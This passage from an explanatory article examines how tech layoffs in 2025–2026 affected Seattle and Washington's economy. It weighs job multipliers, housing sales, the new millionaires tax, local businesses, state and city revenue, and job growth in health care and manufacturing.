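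A bigger problem is that the multiplier predicts how far employment will end up below where it would otherwise have been, not whether the total will rise or fall. The predicted loss of 58,000 jobs over almost four years is about 15,500 a year, and the Seattle region alone was adding roughly 40,000 a year at the peak of the boom. A drop from that pace to no growth is more than large enough to include the predicted loss. The flat total therefore doesn't refute a multiplier of three, but it rules out the simple reading in which losing 14,500 tech jobs causes total employment to fall across the state.

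### Why total employment held up

Some industries grew for reasons that have little to do with tech salaries, such as the need for hospital care. In the Puget Sound region, education and health services grew 3.3% between 2024 and 2025 while the information sector shrank 3.2%, according to the Puget Sound Regional Council.

The definition of a tech job also matters. The association counted 360,900 tech jobs in 2022, about twice the number of jobs in the information sector, so its multiplier applies to a much broader group than the 14,500. CBRE's broader count of Seattle tech workers rose by 24,590 between 2022 and 2025. Multiplying that increase by three would predict a gain of almost 74,000 other jobs.

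The association's figure of three is an average, calculated by dividing all the jobs that tech supports by all the jobs in tech. The marginal effect, which is the effect of one tech job more or less, can differ. A company that cuts 5% of its staff still leases most of its offices and buys most of its services, and a café with 5% fewer customers may not dismiss anyone. Moretti's figure of five comes from changes in employment, so it is closer to a marginal effect, but it can't hold for every existing tech job. In the KQED radio discussion *Tech Layoffs and Higher Than Average Unemployment*, Moretti said that 20% to 25% of Bay Area workers had tech jobs at the peak. If each of those jobs supported five others, tech would account for at least 120% of the region's employment.

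Tech companies can also earn and spend more while they employ fewer people. Washington's economic output grew at an annual rate of 4.5% in the first quarter of 2026, the fastest of any state, and the information sector contributed most, according to KIRO 7's *Washington posts fastest GDP growth in the U.S. to start 2026* (2026). But the state had ranked 45th and 41st in the previous two quarters, and much of the extra income may go to shareholders elsewhere.

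Severance pay and savings delay the effect of layoffs. The people Amazon cut in January 2026 got three months of paid leave and then severance based on their years of service, so many still had money from the company in the summer. People sell stock meant for retirement or take out second mortgages only after severance and unemployment benefits fall short, as the career coach Laura Close described to The Spokesman-Review. Jeff Bellisario, who heads the Bay Area Council Economic Institute, sees the same delay around San Francisco. He adds in IBTimes UK's *Experts Name Exact Trigger* that rising share prices have supported spending by those who kept their jobs. Some of the damage from the 2026 cuts may therefore appear in 2027.

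It is also unclear whether the multiplier is as large when jobs are lost. Moretti told KQED that losing a tech job does mean losing five others, because demand for workers in stores, restaurants and real estate falls when tech cools. That is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size, because the estimate comes mainly from growing cities. The restaurants and apartments that a boom pays for don't vanish when it ends. A laid-off engineer who stays in Seattle still buys groceries and may take a job at a hospital or bank that previously couldn't compete on pay, but the region loses all of the engineer's spending if they leave.

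### Home sales

The housing market shows the clearest local damage. Pending sales, which are agreed but not yet completed, fell 15.6% in the Seattle area in the year to July 2026. That was the steepest fall among the 50 largest US metropolitan areas, according to the property brokerage Redfin, which blames high housing costs and tech layoffs.

| Change, July 2025 to July 2026 | Seattle | San Francisco | San Jose | Houston | United States |
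|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending sales | −15.6% | −2.7% | −6.5% | −14.3% | −0.7% |
| Completed sales | −9.1% | +8.5% | +3.1% | −5.5% | −0.6% |
| Homes for sale | +16.7% | −18.4% | +8.4% | −3.0% | −0.6% |
| Median price | −3.6% | +6.0% | −4.0% | +1.2% | +3.2% |

Mortgage costs explain why sales are low but not why they fell so much in Seattle. The average 30-year mortgage rate was 6.54% in July 2026, which Redfin calls a one-year high, though it was 0.18 percentage points lower than in July 2025. Seattle's median price had also fallen, to $809,479, so a buyer with a 20% deposit would have paid about $4,110 a month for the median home, 5% less than a year earlier. Buyers in San Francisco faced the same rates and a median price almost twice as high, but pending sales there hardly fell.

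Layoffs fit the pattern better, since supply grew while demand shrank. But a fall that large doesn't require tech layoffs, because Houston's was nearly as large and Houston doesn't depend on tech as Seattle does. Chase Costello, a Seattle agent for Redfin, said that tech workers were cautious about layoffs and AI, and that fewer were changing companies or moving to the area. The fall in postings could reduce demand for homes directly, even if nobody loses a job, because fewer developers would get the better offer that lets them buy a bigger house or the Seattle offer that brings them to the area.

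Kimberly Shaeffer, an estate agent who got most of her business from Amazon employees, said in KIRO 7's *‘Scariest time economically since Great Recession,’ layoffs hit struggling Seattle region* that 21 of her 23 relocation clients in 2025 were moving out of Seattle. But she still saw several offers on many single-family homes in January 2026 and didn't expect departures from Amazon alone to bring prices down.

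### Expensive homes and the new income tax

At the top of the market, the effects of layoffs are harder to separate from those of taxes. In 2026 Washington's legislature passed a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, the first income tax in the state's modern history. Lawmakers unveiled the proposal in February, and voters kept the tax in November (Bishop, Stiffler and Schlosser, 2026, *Washington voters keep millionaires tax*). The state will first collect it in 2029. A household with an income of $1.5 million would owe $49,500 a year, while a household of two engineers who earn $400,000 each would owe nothing because their combined income of $800,000 is below the threshold.

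Few buyers of an $809,000 home earn more than $1 million, so the tax can't explain much of the fall across the whole market. It could affect sales of the most expensive homes, but if it had been the main cause, luxury sales should have fallen much further than the rest. Pending sales in the top 5% of the Seattle market fell 15% in the three months to July, about the same as in the market as a whole, according to The Business Times' *Tech hub Seattle’s luxury homes languish*. Seattle's luxury sales did somewhat worse against the national trend, because luxury sales across the country rose 2.6%. The tax, or the loss of highly paid tech jobs, may therefore have had some effect.

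Expensive homes are also taking longer to sell. In the six most expensive Seattle suburbs, homes priced above $2 million were listed for 44 days on average between January and June 2026, compared with 25 days a year earlier and nine in 2022. The increase from nine to 25 days came before lawmakers proposed the income tax, so higher mortgage rates and the end of the hiring boom are better explanations. The increase from 25 to 44 days came when layoffs and the tax debate overlapped, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

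Very wealthy owners had other reasons to leave. Washington introduced a capital gains tax in 2021, and in 2025 it raised its top estate tax rate to 35% before returning it to 20% in 2026. People from Washington bought about 24 of the 171 apartments in a luxury development near Las Vegas. The development's director told The Business Times that many wanted to move before selling a company or a large block of stock, so their purchases are weak evidence of what laid-off developers are doing.

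### Shops and public revenue

Nasima Akhter has run the Spice on Curve food truck near Amazon's offices in the South Lake Union neighbourhood since 2014. She told FOX 13 Seattle in early 2026 that her sales had dropped from $40,000 a month to barely $12,000, which covered the bills but left nothing for repairs. She blames Amazon's layoffs and its transfers of staff to Bellevue.

Layoffs alone can't account for the food truck's 70% fall in sales. Amazon's Seattle office staff shrank by about 18% between 2020 and 2026, and much of that decline came from moving staff to Bellevue, where they presumably now buy their lunch. People working from home also buy less lunch downtown. The truck's customers were office workers, and according to KIRO 7, business traffic to downtown Seattle in January 2026 was at only 60% of its 2019 level, although total visits were at 97% of their pre-pandemic level.

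The effect on state revenue has been modest so far. In June 2026, state forecasters lowered their estimate for the 2025–27 budget period by $427 million because of lower personal income and slower job growth, and lowered the estimate for the following two years by another $450 million, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management. The first cut is less than 1% of two years' revenue, judging by recent monthly collections. Collections from 11 June to 10 July were still 9.2% higher than a year earlier, though recent tax increases may account for part of that growth.

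Seattle's city budget is more exposed than the state's. Fewer than 20 companies pay about $356 million a year through two taxes on high salaries, JumpStart and a newer tax for social housing, according to a consultants' report for business groups that FOX 13 Seattle covered. That is nearly a quarter of what the city collects from businesses. If one of those companies moves a well-paid job to Bellevue, the city loses the tax on it, as it would if the company cut the job.

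### Growth in health care and manufacturing

King County's other industries added more jobs than its information sector lost in the year to September 2026, according to the Washington Employment Security Department.

| King County | Change in jobs, September 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private education and health services | +5,300 |
| Manufacturing | +2,400 |
| Leisure and hospitality | +2,100 |
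| Construction | −300 |
| Retail | −400 |
| Information | −1,600 |
| Professional and business services | −2,900 |
| Wholesale trade | −3,000 |
| All industries | +1,800 |

Restaurants and hotels added jobs, although the multiplier implies they would suffer first. Retail employment barely changed. The manufacturing gain is recent; manufacturing employment in the wider region fell 1.9% between 2024 and 2025.

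The new jobs pay less than the ones the county lost. At the information sector's average of $368,655, the 1,600 lost jobs would have paid about $590 million a year. The 7,700 new jobs in health, education and manufacturing would match that if they paid an average of about $77,000, which seems achievable. This comparison leaves out the losses in professional services and wholesale trade.

Washington's unemployment rate fell to 4.8% in September, its third monthly fall in a row (Seattle DJC, *State jobless rate dips to 4.8%*, 2026). It was 5.1% in February (KIRO 7, *WA unemployment rises to 5.1% as job growth slows*, 2026).

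King County's unemployment rate was also 4.8% in September, but only the state's figure is seasonally adjusted. Without that adjustment, the state's rate was 4.3% and the national rate 4.0%, so unemployment was higher in the county with most of the tech jobs. The county's rate was the same as a year earlier. The number of residents working or looking for work rose by about 15,300 over the year, and nearly all of the increase was in people with jobs, so discouraged people giving up their job searches does not explain the unchanged rate.
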